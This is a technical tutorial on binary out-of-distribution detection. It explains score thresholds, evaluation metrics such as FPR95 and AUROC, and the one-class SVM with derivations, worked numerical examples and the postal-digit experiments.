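# Binary out-of-distribution detection: one-class SVMs, ODIN and Monte Carlo dropout

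## What an in-or-out detector decides and how its errors are measured

A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs will label a picture of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", sometimes with high confidence, because a feature that separates cats from dogs can appear on an aeroplane by accident. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use this case to argue that nothing in training on the familiar classes alone makes a model learn the features that would set an aeroplane apart. Out-of-distribution detection aims to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the label. A detector declares each input "in" if it judges that the input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and "out" if it judges that the input comes from another distribution. An input from another distribution is called an outlier. When a detector flags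 one, a driving system can hand control back to the driver, and a diagnostic model can pass the scan to a doctor.

Statisticians have studied unusual data points for many decades, but work on neural networks under the name "out-of-distribution detection" took off only around 2016. Three influential methods take quite different approaches. The one-class support vector machine (SVM), published in 2001, draws a boundary around the training data. Monte Carlo dropout, from 2016, switches off random parts of a neural network and measures how much the outputs vary. ODIN, from 2017, changes the input slightly and then measures a classifier's confidence.

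### A score and a threshold

Underneath, all three have the same form. The detector computes a single number $s(x)$ for the input $x$, the score, and compares it with a cut-off $\tau$, the threshold:

$$
\text{verdict}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{in} & \text{if } s(x)\ge\tau\\ \text{out} & \text{if } s(x)<\tau\end{cases}
$$

A high score here means the input looks familiar. Some papers use the opposite sign, so that a high score means the input looks unfamiliar, but this makes no substantive difference.

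*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) frames the same rule as a hypothesis test on a sample of size one. The null hypothesis is that $x$ came from the training distribution $P$, and the alternative is that it came from some member of a family of other distributions. The test is hard because the decision rests on a single input and the alternative is usually vague. If the designer knew exactly which foreign distribution to expect, the natural score would compare the input's likelihood under the two distributions, but the designer seldom knows this.

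Researchers also disagree on how much the outlier distribution must differ from the training distribution. The original ODIN paper, *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), requires only that the two be distinct. Distinct distributions can overlap, in which case some inputs could have come from either and no detector can sort them all correctly. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, requires almost all of the outlier distribution's probability to lie in a region where the training distribution has practically none. For example, a car is out of distribution for a dataset of labelled animals because a car paired with its label has no chance of appearing there.

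Out-of-distribution detection is easily confused with anomaly detection. As Li and colleagues use the term, anomaly detection looks for inputs that differ markedly from other data points, and these may be rare members of the training distribution. A dog in a raincoat may be an anomaly in a collection of dog photographs even though the source of the photographs has not changed. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead distinguish anomaly detection by its training set, which may already contain some abnormal examples, and they acknowledge that researchers use the names interchangeably.

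The other related problem is generalisation, which aims to keep the classifier's labels correct when the data change. Detection has nearly the opposite aim, which is to flag a changed input instead of labelling it. The same input can't be treated both ways, so someone has to decide which changes the classifier should handle and which the detector should report.

### Which changes should count as foreign

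The usual way to decide what counts as out-of-distribution starts from two kinds of shift, which *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines formally. Under covariate shift, the classes are the same but their appearance changes, so the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the relation of label to input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Under semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes that have no label in the training set. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, a blurred dog is a covariate shift and an aeroplane is a semantic shift.

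Taken literally, the definition of "out" covers both, since a blurred photograph comes from a different distribution if the training photographs were all sharp. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a widely used survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), explains that most of the field nevertheless defines "distribution" by labels. This makes sense for a dog classifier, because the right answer for the blurred photograph is still "dog", which the classifier can give. A person sorting the pictures would not set it aside as unknown, and a detector that flags it discards a correct answer.

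Existing detectors often flag images of known classes as outliers when the images are corrupted or restyled. Zhang and colleagues tested classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, first in the standard way and then with corrupted, restyled and re-collected pictures of the same classes added to the "in" side. When the outliers closely resembled the known classes, the added pictures lowered most detectors' AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 50% is chance, by more than ten points. The AUROC of the simplest detector, which uses the classifier's confidence, fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

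The ImageNet-OOD experiments of Yang and colleagues suggest a reason: recent detectors respond in good part to changes in appearance. Yang's team assembled 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1K but within the same parent collection, so that the classes were new but the look of the pictures hardly changed. They removed doubtful cases by hand, such as violas, which most people cannot tell from violins in a photograph. At comparable visual distance from the training images, recent detectors responded more strongly to restyled pictures of familiar classes than to the new classes. In one case, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but dropped the image by nearly 40% in the ranking of two detectors' scores.

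Sometimes the operator wants that. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* describes a 2024 paper's night-time driving system, where familiar categories appear under conditions that could well reduce its accuracy.

The survey by Yang and colleagues adds medical images and other high-risk uses, where a model should make predictions only on data exactly like its training data and reject everything else. A more radical proposal ignores the two kinds of shift and counts an input as in if the classifier labels it correctly and as out if it does not. This task is called failure detection, and several groups have found that no recent detector beats plain classifier confidence at it.

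Even the training labels do not always determine whether an input is out of distribution. If the training classes are "dog" and "vehicle", the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat could count as either a new class or an unusual animal. Yang and colleagues removed such ambiguous classes from their dataset, which is sensible for a benchmark, but a deployed system cannot exclude them.

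A binary verdict also doesn't show which kind of shift has occurred. Jaziri and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as training data and found that common scores separated familiar images from foreign ones well, but that the scores of different kinds of foreign image overlapped heavily. An operator who learns only that an image is "out" can't tell whether the camera lens needs cleaning or the model needs a new class.

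Outliers also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For a dog classifier, a wolf is a near outlier (the example in *Vision Also You Need*, 2026) and a page of handwritten digits is a far one. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the near outliers are photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far ones are digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes, which leave no obvious way to judge closeness by meaning, so they grouped its outlier sets by how hard they were to detect. Near outliers are therefore harder to detect in that benchmark partly because the groups were defined that way.

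### What each design has to work with

Of the three methods, the one-class SVM requires the least training information because it doesn't need class labels. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001) extended the support vector algorithm, originally a method for separating labelled classes, to unlabelled data. Someone who has only a log of normal sensor readings can therefore use it. However, its training provides no information for distinguishing a change of lighting from a change of class.

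ODIN starts from a trained classifier and does not retrain it. For each class $i$ the classifier produces a raw number $f_i(x)$, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$
p_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}
$$

The softmax score is the largest probability that a classifier's softmax assigns to any known class. With logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the score is $e^4/(e^4+e^1)\approx 0.95$. Logits of −2 and −5 give the same score, because only the differences between logits matter. The probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, so none is left for "neither". ODIN modifies this score, and its original version used some outlier images to choose its settings.

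Monte Carlo dropout needs a network trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to keep the network from fitting its data too closely. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) keep dropout on after training, run the same input through the network several times, and use the variation among the outputs to measure uncertainty. They proposed this partly because a model can be uncertain even when its softmax output is high. The method does not require changing the network itself.

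### Counting the errors

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an in-distribution input that the detector labels as out, and a miss is an outlier that it labels as in. Raising the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses.

For example, a detector might give five in-distribution inputs scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and four outliers scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It accepts every input that scores at or above the threshold.

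| Threshold | In-distribution inputs accepted | Outliers accepted (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.6 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.4 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Accepting 80% of the in-distribution inputs therefore means accepting 25% of the outliers. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Five in-distribution inputs are too few to reach exactly 95%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.4, which accepts all five and gives an FPR95 of 50%. A detector whose scores carry no information accepts outliers and in-distribution inputs at the same rate, so its FPR95 is about 95%.

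AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier, so we can calculate it by counting pairs. The example has 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. The in-distribution inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all four outliers, those at 0.7 and 0.6 each score higher than three, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two. That makes 16 pairs out of 20, an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

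AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can be useless as a probability and still work for detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, far too high for inputs that contain no digit, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher, so the AUROC was 90%.

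A bad detector can still have a good AUROC. Liang and colleagues measured the plain softmax score on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set like CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, using random noise as the outliers. The AUROC was 81.8%, but the FPR95 was 95.4%, no better than that of a detector with no information. Most real photographs scored above most of the noise, but the lowest-scoring 5% scored below nearly all of it, so a threshold low enough to accept the other 95% also accepted nearly all the noise. A deployed detector runs at one threshold, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out in its comparison of detectors for reinforcement learning, whereas AUROC averages over all thresholds, which may include ones that nobody would use.

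Published FPR95 figures can also mislead because papers differ on which class is "positive". Liang and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive, which gives the definition above, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does the same. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers, so it measures false alarms, whereas the definition above measures missed outliers. *What Information Matters?* (2026) also defines FPR95 as a false-alarm rate.

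The two versions give different numbers for the same detector. In the example, catching at least 95% of four outliers means catching all four, so the threshold must rise above 0.75. That threshold rejects the inputs at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, so the figure is 60% instead of 50%. An operator can find the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs using only scores on familiar data, but needs scores on outliers to find the threshold that catches 95% of them.

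AUROC does not depend on which class is called positive, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another common measure, changes with the choice of positive class and with the proportion of outliers in the test set. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore reported AUPR with each class as positive. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against photographs of scenes, it was 89% with the CIFAR-10 images as positive and 97% with the scenes as positive.

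## The one-class support vector machine

A factory with a log of readings from a healthy machine might want an alarm for readings that do not fit the log. Weinstein (2009), in *Support Vector Novelty Detection*, a set of seminar slides on the one-class SVM, lists several established ways to build one. The factory could fit a mixture of Gaussians to the log and flag readings with low likelihood, or cluster the log and flag readings far from every cluster. Weinstein objects that these methods solve harder problems than the task requires. The alarm needs only a boundary between normal and abnormal readings, but a density estimate must also capture how much more common one normal reading is than another, which is very difficult when each reading has hundreds of components.

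In a 1999 technical report and a 2001 journal article, Schölkopf and colleagues proposed finding the boundary directly. Given data from an unknown distribution $P$, they look for a simple region $S$ such that a new point from $P$ falls outside $S$ with a probability, the false-alarm rate, that the designer chooses in advance. In the technical report they required only that this rate stay below the chosen value, and in the journal abstract that it equal the value. The region also has to be small, because a region that covers the whole input space raises no false alarms but catches no outliers.

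### Feature maps and the Gaussian kernel

The simplest boundary is a hyperplane: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent flat surface in more. Hyperplanes are easy to compute but seldom fit the shape of real data. Support vector methods keep the hyperplane and change the space in which it lies. A feature map $\Phi$ turns each input $x$ into a vector $\Phi(x)$ in another space, the feature space, which usually has more dimensions. For an input with two components, one such map is

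$$
\Phi(x_1,x_2)=\left(x_1^2,\ \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2\right)
$$

A circle around the origin consists of the inputs with $x_1^2+x_2^2=r^2$. In the feature space, the first and last coordinates of these points add up to $r^2$, so the points lie on a plane. A plane in the feature space can therefore give a circular boundary in the original input space.

Computing $\Phi(x)$ can be slow, or impossible if the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. However, the one-class SVM only ever needs dot products between mapped points, and a kernel function supplies these without the map:

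$$
k(x,y)=\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(y)
$$

For the map above, the kernel is $(x\cdot y)^2$, which takes one dot product of the original inputs and one squaring. The usual choice for the one-class SVM is the Gaussian kernel,

$$
k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/c}
$$

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so it measures their similarity. The width $c$ sets how quickly the similarity fades, and choosing it well is one of the method's main practical difficulties. The kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions. For inputs that are single numbers, with $c=1$, the coordinates of $\Phi(x)$ are $e^{-x^2}\sqrt{2^n/n!}\;x^n$ for $n=0,1,2,\dots$. The inner product of two such vectors is an infinite sum, which the kernel computes as a single exponential.

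With the Gaussian kernel, a hyperplane can always separate the mapped data from the origin of the feature space. Since $k(x,x)=1$, every mapped point has length 1, so all of them lie on a sphere of radius 1. Since $k(x,y)$ is positive, any two of them are less than 90° apart. Now add up all $\ell$ mapped training points to get the vector $w_0=\sum_i\Phi(x_i)$. For any training point $x_j$,

$$
w_0\cdot\Phi(x_j)=\sum_i k(x_i,x_j)\ \ge\ k(x_j,x_j)=1
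$$

whereas the dot product of $w_0$ with the origin is 0. The hyperplane $w_0\cdot z=\tfrac12$ therefore has every training point on one side and the origin on the other, however scattered the data. Without a feature map this can fail: no cut on a line puts the points −1 and 1 on one side and 0 on the other.

An ordinary support vector machine needs examples from two classes. The one-class version uses the origin in place of the second class, so it can be trained without negative examples.

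### The hyperplane farthest from the origin

Many hyperplanes separate the data from the origin, and the method chooses the one farthest from the origin. A hyperplane consists of the points $z$ with $w\cdot z=\rho$, where $w$ is a weight vector and $\rho$ an offset, and its distance from the origin is $\rho/\lVert w\rVert$. The detector accepts $x$ if $w\cdot\Phi(x)\ge\rho$. On the unit sphere, the accepted points form a cap that shrinks as the hyperplane moves away from the origin. The accepted region is therefore small in the feature space, but it may not have the smallest possible volume in the input space.

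Insisting that every training point fall inside would let a single bad reading pull the boundary outwards. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore allow violations at a price. They solve

$$
\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\ \ \frac12\lVert w\rVert^2+\frac{1}{\nu\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\xi_i-\rho
\qquad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge0
$$

The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which training point $i$ falls short of the offset, and it is zero for points inside the region. The setting $\nu$ (nu), a number above 0 and at most 1, controls how heavily slack is penalized. A small $\nu$ means a large penalty, so few training points end up outside the region.

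Minimising $\frac12\lVert w\rVert^2-\rho$ pushes the hyperplane away from the origin. To see why, suppose that no slack is allowed, fix a unit vector $u$, and let $m$ be the smallest value of $u\cdot\Phi(x_i)$ over the training points. A hyperplane perpendicular to $u$ can then lie at most $m$ from the origin without cutting off a training point. If $w$ has length $t$ in this direction, the largest permitted offset is $\rho=tm$, and the objective becomes $\frac12t^2-tm$. This is smallest at $t=m$, where it equals $-\frac12m^2$, so the objective is lowest in the direction with the largest distance $m$.

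### From the primal problem to a score

The vector $w$ may have infinitely many components, so a computer cannot search for it directly. The standard way round this is to introduce a multiplier for each constraint, $\alpha_i\ge0$ for the offset constraint of point $i$ and $\beta_i\ge0$ for $\xi_i\ge0$, and to combine everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$
L=\frac12\lVert w\rVert^2+\frac{1}{\nu\ell}\sum_i\xi_i-\rho-\sum_i\alpha_i\bigl(w\cdot\Phi(x_i)-\rho+\xi_i\bigr)-\sum_i\beta_i\xi_i
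$$

At the solution, the derivatives of $L$ with respect to $w$, $\xi_i$ and $\rho$ are all zero, which gives

$$
w=\sum_i\alpha_i\Phi(x_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{1}{\nu\ell}-\beta_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1
$$

Because $\beta_i$ cannot be negative, no $\alpha_i$ can exceed $1/(\nu\ell)$. Putting these results back into $L$ cancels every term with $\xi_i$ or $\rho$ and leaves $-\frac12\lVert w\rVert^2$, which we now have to maximise over the multipliers. Reversing the sign and writing the dot products as kernels gives the dual problem:

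$$
\min_{\alpha}\ \ \frac12\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)
\qquad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le\frac{1}{\nu\ell},\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1
$$

The dual problem replaces the infinite-dimensional vector $w$ with $\ell$ unknown numbers, one weight per training point. These weights are non-negative and sum to one, so $w$ is a weighted average of the mapped points. Solving the dual problem means finding the shortest such average that respects the cap on each weight. An average is short when the vectors in it point in different directions, so the solution tends to put weight on points at the edge of the data and none on points in the middle. The points with positive weight are the support vectors.

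The rule for a new input $x$ then has the form of a score and a threshold:

$$
s(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x),\qquad \text{accept } x \text{ if } s(x)\ge\rho
$$

The score is a weighted average of the similarity between $x$ and each support vector. It doesn't use the other training points, so the detector can discard them.

The offset $\rho$ vanished from the dual problem, but the weights determine it. At the solution, each multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. Take a training point whose weight lies strictly between 0 and the cap. Its $\beta_i$ is positive, so its slack is zero, and its $\alpha_i$ is positive, so its score equals the offset exactly. Hence

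$$
\rho=\sum_j\alpha_j\,k(x_j,x_i)\qquad\text{for any } i \text{ with } 0<\alpha_i<\frac{1}{\nu\ell}
$$

Weinstein considers it an advantage that the solution provides the threshold without tuning or guessing. However, the designer still has to choose $\nu$, which largely determines the threshold.

At $\nu=1$ the method reduces to density estimation. Each weight is then capped at $1/\ell$, so the weights can sum to one only if they all equal $1/\ell$. The score is therefore the average of the kernels around all the training points, which is, up to a constant factor, the classical Parzen window estimate of a probability density. For smaller $\nu$ the score is still a density of this kind, but uses only the support vectors.

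Schölkopf and colleagues compared the two on artificial two-dimensional data, adjusting the offset each time so that 10% of the points fell outside. The Parzen version followed the shape of the data poorly at the chosen kernel width because it averaged over every point, though a different width might have suited it better. They had to adjust the offset by hand because the optimisation no longer fixes it at $\nu=1$. Once $\rho$ exceeds every training score, raising it further leaves the objective unchanged, so the returned region may contain no training points.

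### What ν guarantees

The setting $\nu$ comes from earlier work on regression by largely the same group. Support vector regression fits a tube around a curve and ignores errors inside the tube, and users originally had to fix the tube's width in advance. Schölkopf, Smola and colleagues (2000), in *New Support Vector Algorithms*, made the width part of the optimisation and set a price on it, $\nu$, which turned out to limit the fraction of points outside the tube. For the one-class SVM, the corresponding result is known as the ν-property. It assumes that the solution has $\rho\ne0$, which with the Gaussian kernel is automatic because every score is positive. It has three parts:

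- At most a fraction $\nu$ of the training points fall outside the region.
- At least a fraction $\nu$ of the training points are support vectors.
- As the training set grows, both fractions converge to $\nu$ with probability 1, provided that the points are independent draws from a distribution with no discrete components and that the kernel is analytic (infinitely smooth, in a strong sense) and not constant.

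The cap on the weights limits how many training points can lie outside the region. A point outside has positive slack, so its $\beta_i$ is zero and its weight equals the maximum, $1/(\nu\ell)$. Because the weights sum to one, at most $\nu\ell$ points can have this weight. The same sum determines the minimum number of support vectors. Each contributes at most $1/(\nu\ell)$, so there must be at least $\nu\ell$ of them.

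Every support vector lies either outside the region or exactly on its boundary. The fractions of support vectors and outliers therefore converge only if the share of points on the boundary shrinks to zero as the data grow. If the distribution has no discrete components, no single value has a positive probability, and a boundary fixed in advance would almost never pass through a data point. But the algorithm fits the boundary to the data. For the regression case, Schölkopf and colleagues addressed this by showing that the share of points on the edge vanishes simultaneously for all the functions the method could return. A sensor that reports exactly zero a third of the time violates the condition on the distribution, because a third of the data can then lie on the boundary.

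The effect of $\nu$ on the threshold $\rho$ can be derived less formally by holding $w$ fixed and raising $\rho$ by a tiny amount $h$. The term $-\rho$ lowers the objective by $h$, while each point outside the region adds $h/(\nu\ell)$ to the penalty. Raising $\rho$ therefore lowers the objective as long as fewer than $\nu\ell$ points are outside, and increases it once more than $\nu\ell$ are. The best threshold is the value with a fraction $\nu$ of the training scores below it.

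In one artificial data set used by Schölkopf and colleagues, $\nu=0.5$ left 43% of the points outside the boundary and made 54% of all points support vectors. With $\nu=0.1$, 3% were outside and 24% were support vectors. A few stray points in one corner barely affected the boundary at $\nu=0.5$, but at $\nu=0.1$ the algorithm could no longer leave them out.

### Solving the problem two weights at a time

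A general-purpose solver can handle the dual problem, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of training points. Schölkopf and colleagues adapted a faster method, sequential minimal optimisation, which Platt had developed for ordinary support vector machines. It changes as few weights as possible at each step. Changing a single weight would break the rule that they sum to one, so the smallest possible step changes two, adding to one what it takes from the other. With all the other weights fixed, the best transfer has an exact formula. The amount that should move from point 1 to point 2 is

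$$
\frac{s(x_1)-s(x_2)}{k(x_1,x_1)+k(x_2,x_2)-2k(x_1,x_2)}
$$

cut short if either weight would leave the range from 0 to $1/(\nu\ell)$. Weight thus moves from the point with the higher score to the point with the lower one. The algorithm repeats this for different pairs until no transfer improves the objective.

A small example uses the training points 0, 1 and 3, the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2}$ and $\nu=0.9$. The similarities are $e^{-1}\approx0.368$ between 0 and 1, $e^{-4}\approx0.018$ between 1 and 3, and $e^{-9}\approx0.0001$ between 0 and 3. Each weight is at most $1/(0.9\times3)\approx0.370$.

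The weights start equal, at 0.333, which gives points 0, 1 and 3 scores of 0.456, 0.462 and 0.339. For points 1 and 3, the formula gives a transfer of $(0.462-0.339)/(2-2\times0.018)\approx0.062$ from point 1 to point 3, but the cap limits it to 0.037. Point 3 now has weight 0.370 and point 1 has 0.296. This changes the scores of points 0 and 1 to 0.442 and 0.426, so the next step moves $(0.442-0.426)/(2-2\times0.368)\approx0.013$ from point 0 to point 1. After that, no transfer helps, so the weights are final.

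| Input | Weight | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | 0.320 | 0.434 | in, on the boundary |
| 1 (training) | 0.309 | 0.434 | in, on the boundary |
| 3 (training) | 0.370 | 0.376 | out |
| 0.5 (new) | none | 0.491 | in |
| 2 (new) | none | 0.256 | out |

Points 0 and 1 have weights strictly between zero and the cap, so their common score is the offset, $\rho\approx0.434$. Point 3 has a weight equal to the cap, but its score is 0.376, so it falls outside the accepted region. The new input 0.5 is close to both 0 and 1, and the detector accepts it because its score is $(0.320+0.309)\times e^{-0.25}+0.370\times e^{-6.25}\approx0.491$, which is above the offset. The new input 2 lies between two training points but is close to neither, so the detector rejects it. The accepted region is the interval from 0 to 1.

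The ν-property holds here, though it is not very informative for so small a set. One point lies outside, where at most 2.7 are allowed, and all three are support vectors, which meets the minimum of 2.7. The setting $\nu=0.9$ is far higher than usual, but any value below about 0.82 leaves none of these points outside. The cap is then high enough for point 3 to take a weight of 0.405. With that weight, all three points have the same score, 0.411, and lie on the boundary. The region then includes a tiny separate piece next to 3, but the input 2 remains outside.

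### The enclosing ball

Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, approached the same task with a different shape. Their method, support vector data description, looks for the smallest ball that contains the data. It also works in a feature space, where a ball can correspond to a more flexible boundary around the original inputs. In the notation of Schölkopf and colleagues, who included a version of it in their own article, the problem is to find a centre $a$ and a radius $R$ that solve

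$$
\min_{R,\,\xi,\,a}\ \ R^2+\frac{1}{\nu\ell}\sum_i\xi_i
\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\Phi(x_i)-a\rVert^2\le R^2+\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge0
$$

Repeating the steps of the earlier derivation gives the centre as a weighted average of the mapped points, $a=\sum_i\alpha_i\Phi(x_i)$. The weights have the same cap and the same sum as before, and they solve

$$
\min_{\alpha}\ \ \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)-\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x_i)
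$$

Suppose $k(x,x)$ has the same value $\kappa$ for every input, as it does for the Gaussian kernel and any other kernel that depends only on the difference $x-y$. Since the weights sum to one, the subtracted sum equals $\kappa$ for any choice of weights. Removing this constant and halving what remains does not change which weights minimize the objective, so the ball and the hyperplane have the same weights.

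They also accept the same inputs. The squared distance from a mapped input to the centre is

$$
\lVert\Phi(x)-a\rVert^2=\kappa-2\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)+\lVert a\rVert^2
$$

The only part of the squared distance to the centre that varies with $x$ is the one-class SVM's score with a minus sign, so a shorter distance means a higher score. The surface of the ball passes through the same support vectors as the hyperplane, so the cut-offs agree too. For the points 0, 1 and 3, the squared radius is about 0.544. Point 3 is outside the ball, at a squared distance of 0.660, and the new input 0.5 is inside, at 0.430.

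Schölkopf and colleagues explain the match geometrically. If $k(x,x)$ is constant, all mapped points lie on a sphere around the origin. The smallest ball around the mapped points meets that sphere in the smallest cap containing those points, and the hyperplane farthest from the origin cuts off the same cap.

With other kernels, the two methods can give very different results. For example, if the training points are 2 and 4, there is no feature map (so $k(x,y)=xy$), and neither point may fall outside, then the smallest "ball" is the interval from 2 to 4. The hyperplane farthest from the origin is the point 2, and everything above it counts as inside, including 1,000. Both methods remain in use. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) says such boundary methods avoid strong assumptions about the distribution of the data.

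### The postal digits

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the one-class SVM on 9,298 handwritten digits that the U.S. Postal Service had scanned from envelopes. Each is a grey image of 16 × 16 pixels, so an input has 256 components. They kept the last 2,007 images for testing, 359 zeros and 1,648 other digits, and trained the detector only on the zeros among the rest, about 1,200 images. The other digits are outliers because the detector saw none of them in training, but they are fairly near outliers, in the same format as the zeros and often in similar handwriting.

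| | ν = 50% | ν = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Training zeros outside the region | 49% | 4% |
| Training zeros that are support vectors | 50% | 6% |
| Test zeros accepted | 44% | 91% |
| Other test digits accepted (misses) | 0% | 7% |

At $\nu=50\%$ the detector accepted no other digits but rejected more than half of the zeros, which would make it useless for sorting mail. At $\nu=5\%$ it accepted 91% of the zeros and about 115 of the 1,648 other digits. That is a good result for a method trained only on zeros, although it concerns a single digit in one collection.

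The ν-property closely matches the training figures but not the test figures. With $\nu=5\%$, the detector rejected 9% of the test zeros, about 32 images, compared with about 18 at a 5% rate. With $\nu=50\%$, it rejected 56%. The ν-property limits the fraction of training points that fall outside the boundary. Because the algorithm fitted the boundary to those points, new points from the same source can fall outside more often. The test zeros may also have differed slightly from the training zeros, widening the gap. Setting $\nu$ to 5% therefore doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%.

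Schölkopf and colleagues proved a bound for new points, but only for a slightly larger region, with the offset lowered from $\rho$ to $\rho-\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$. The bound gets worse as $\gamma$ shrinks and as the total shortfall of the training points grows. Weinstein judges the bound too loose to apply directly in practice, with one quantity in it too large by a factor of more than 50.

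In a further experiment, Schölkopf and colleagues used the method to find odd images within a collection. They trained the detector on the 2,007 test images, with all ten digits together, and ranked the images by score. They added each image's class label to its pixels as extra components, so that an ordinary-looking digit with the wrong label could also stand out. Most of the twenty lowest-scoring images were atypical or mislabeled. Someone cleaning a data set could use such a ranking to decide which images to check by hand, and the exact threshold hardly matters for that purpose.

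They repeated the training for a range of settings and timed it on a 450 MHz Pentium II, a desktop processor of the period:

| ν | Images outside | Support vectors | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 36 |
| 5% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 36 |
| 10% | 6.2% | 13.7% | 65 |
| 50% | 47.4% | 51.2% | 1,284 |
| 90% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 2,349 |

The share of images outside the boundary always stays below $\nu$ and the share of support vectors above it, but the gap is wide when $\nu$ is small. At $\nu=5\%$ the detector left out only 1.4% of the images, about 28, so even on the training data $\nu$ gave only an upper limit on the share rejected. Training at $\nu=90\%$ took about 65 times as long as at 5%, which Schölkopf and colleagues link to the large number of weights at their upper limit. Designers would normally want small settings, since few applications can tolerate rejecting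 half of their normal inputs.

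## What the one-class SVM assumes, and its deep-network successors

The one-class SVM can work without labels or example outliers only if four assumptions hold. The training points must be independent draws from one distribution, and only a few can be contaminated. Outliers must lie towards the origin of the feature space. Distance, as measured by the kernel, must reflect the differences that matter. This last assumption is the hardest to meet, and later work has mostly focused on it.

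### Independent and mostly clean training data

The first two parts of the ν-property follow from the optimisation, so they hold for any training set. The convergence of the rejected share to $\nu$, and any claim about new inputs, require independent draws. Readings in a factory log are often not independent. Those taken a second apart are nearly identical, and ten thousand from one summer afternoon may be less informative than a hundred spread over a year. A boundary fitted to the afternoon's readings satisfies the ν-property on the log but can still raise false alarms all winter. Testing it on held-back readings from the same afternoon won't reveal the problem.

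The log may also contain faults that nobody noticed. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) describes $\nu$ as a way to build in a prior belief about the share of outliers in the training data. However, $\nu$ limits only how many training points fall outside, and the optimisation decides which ones. In the earlier example with training points 0, 1 and 3, $\nu=0.9$ left the stray point 3 outside. If the reading 3 occurs twice, each weight is at most $1/(0.9\times4)\approx0.278$. Points 0 and 1 reach this cap, and the two copies of 3 share the remaining 0.444. The score of 3 is then about 0.450, which becomes the offset, while 0 and 1 score 0.380 and 0.388. The detector therefore accepts the bad reading and rejects both good ones, because each copy of 3 raises the other's score.

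Half of that tiny log is bad, which is extreme, and the method can work at more realistic rates. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fitted its detectors on data that included the anomalies, such as 146 spam messages among 3,578 emails. The spam formed compact clusters, yet a one-class SVM on one set of text features reached an AUROC of 96%.

### Outliers towards the origin

Schölkopf and colleagues conceded that separating the data from the origin assumes in advance that outliers lie on the origin's side. Without a feature map, a detector can therefore accept outliers on the other side, as the one trained on 2 and 4 did with 1,000.

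With the Gaussian kernel, the assumption is much weaker. An input far from all the training points has almost no similarity to them, so its score is close to 0, which is also the origin's score. "Towards the origin" therefore means little more than "unlike the training data", and the kernel width determines how unlike the data an input must be to be rejected.

### The width of the kernel

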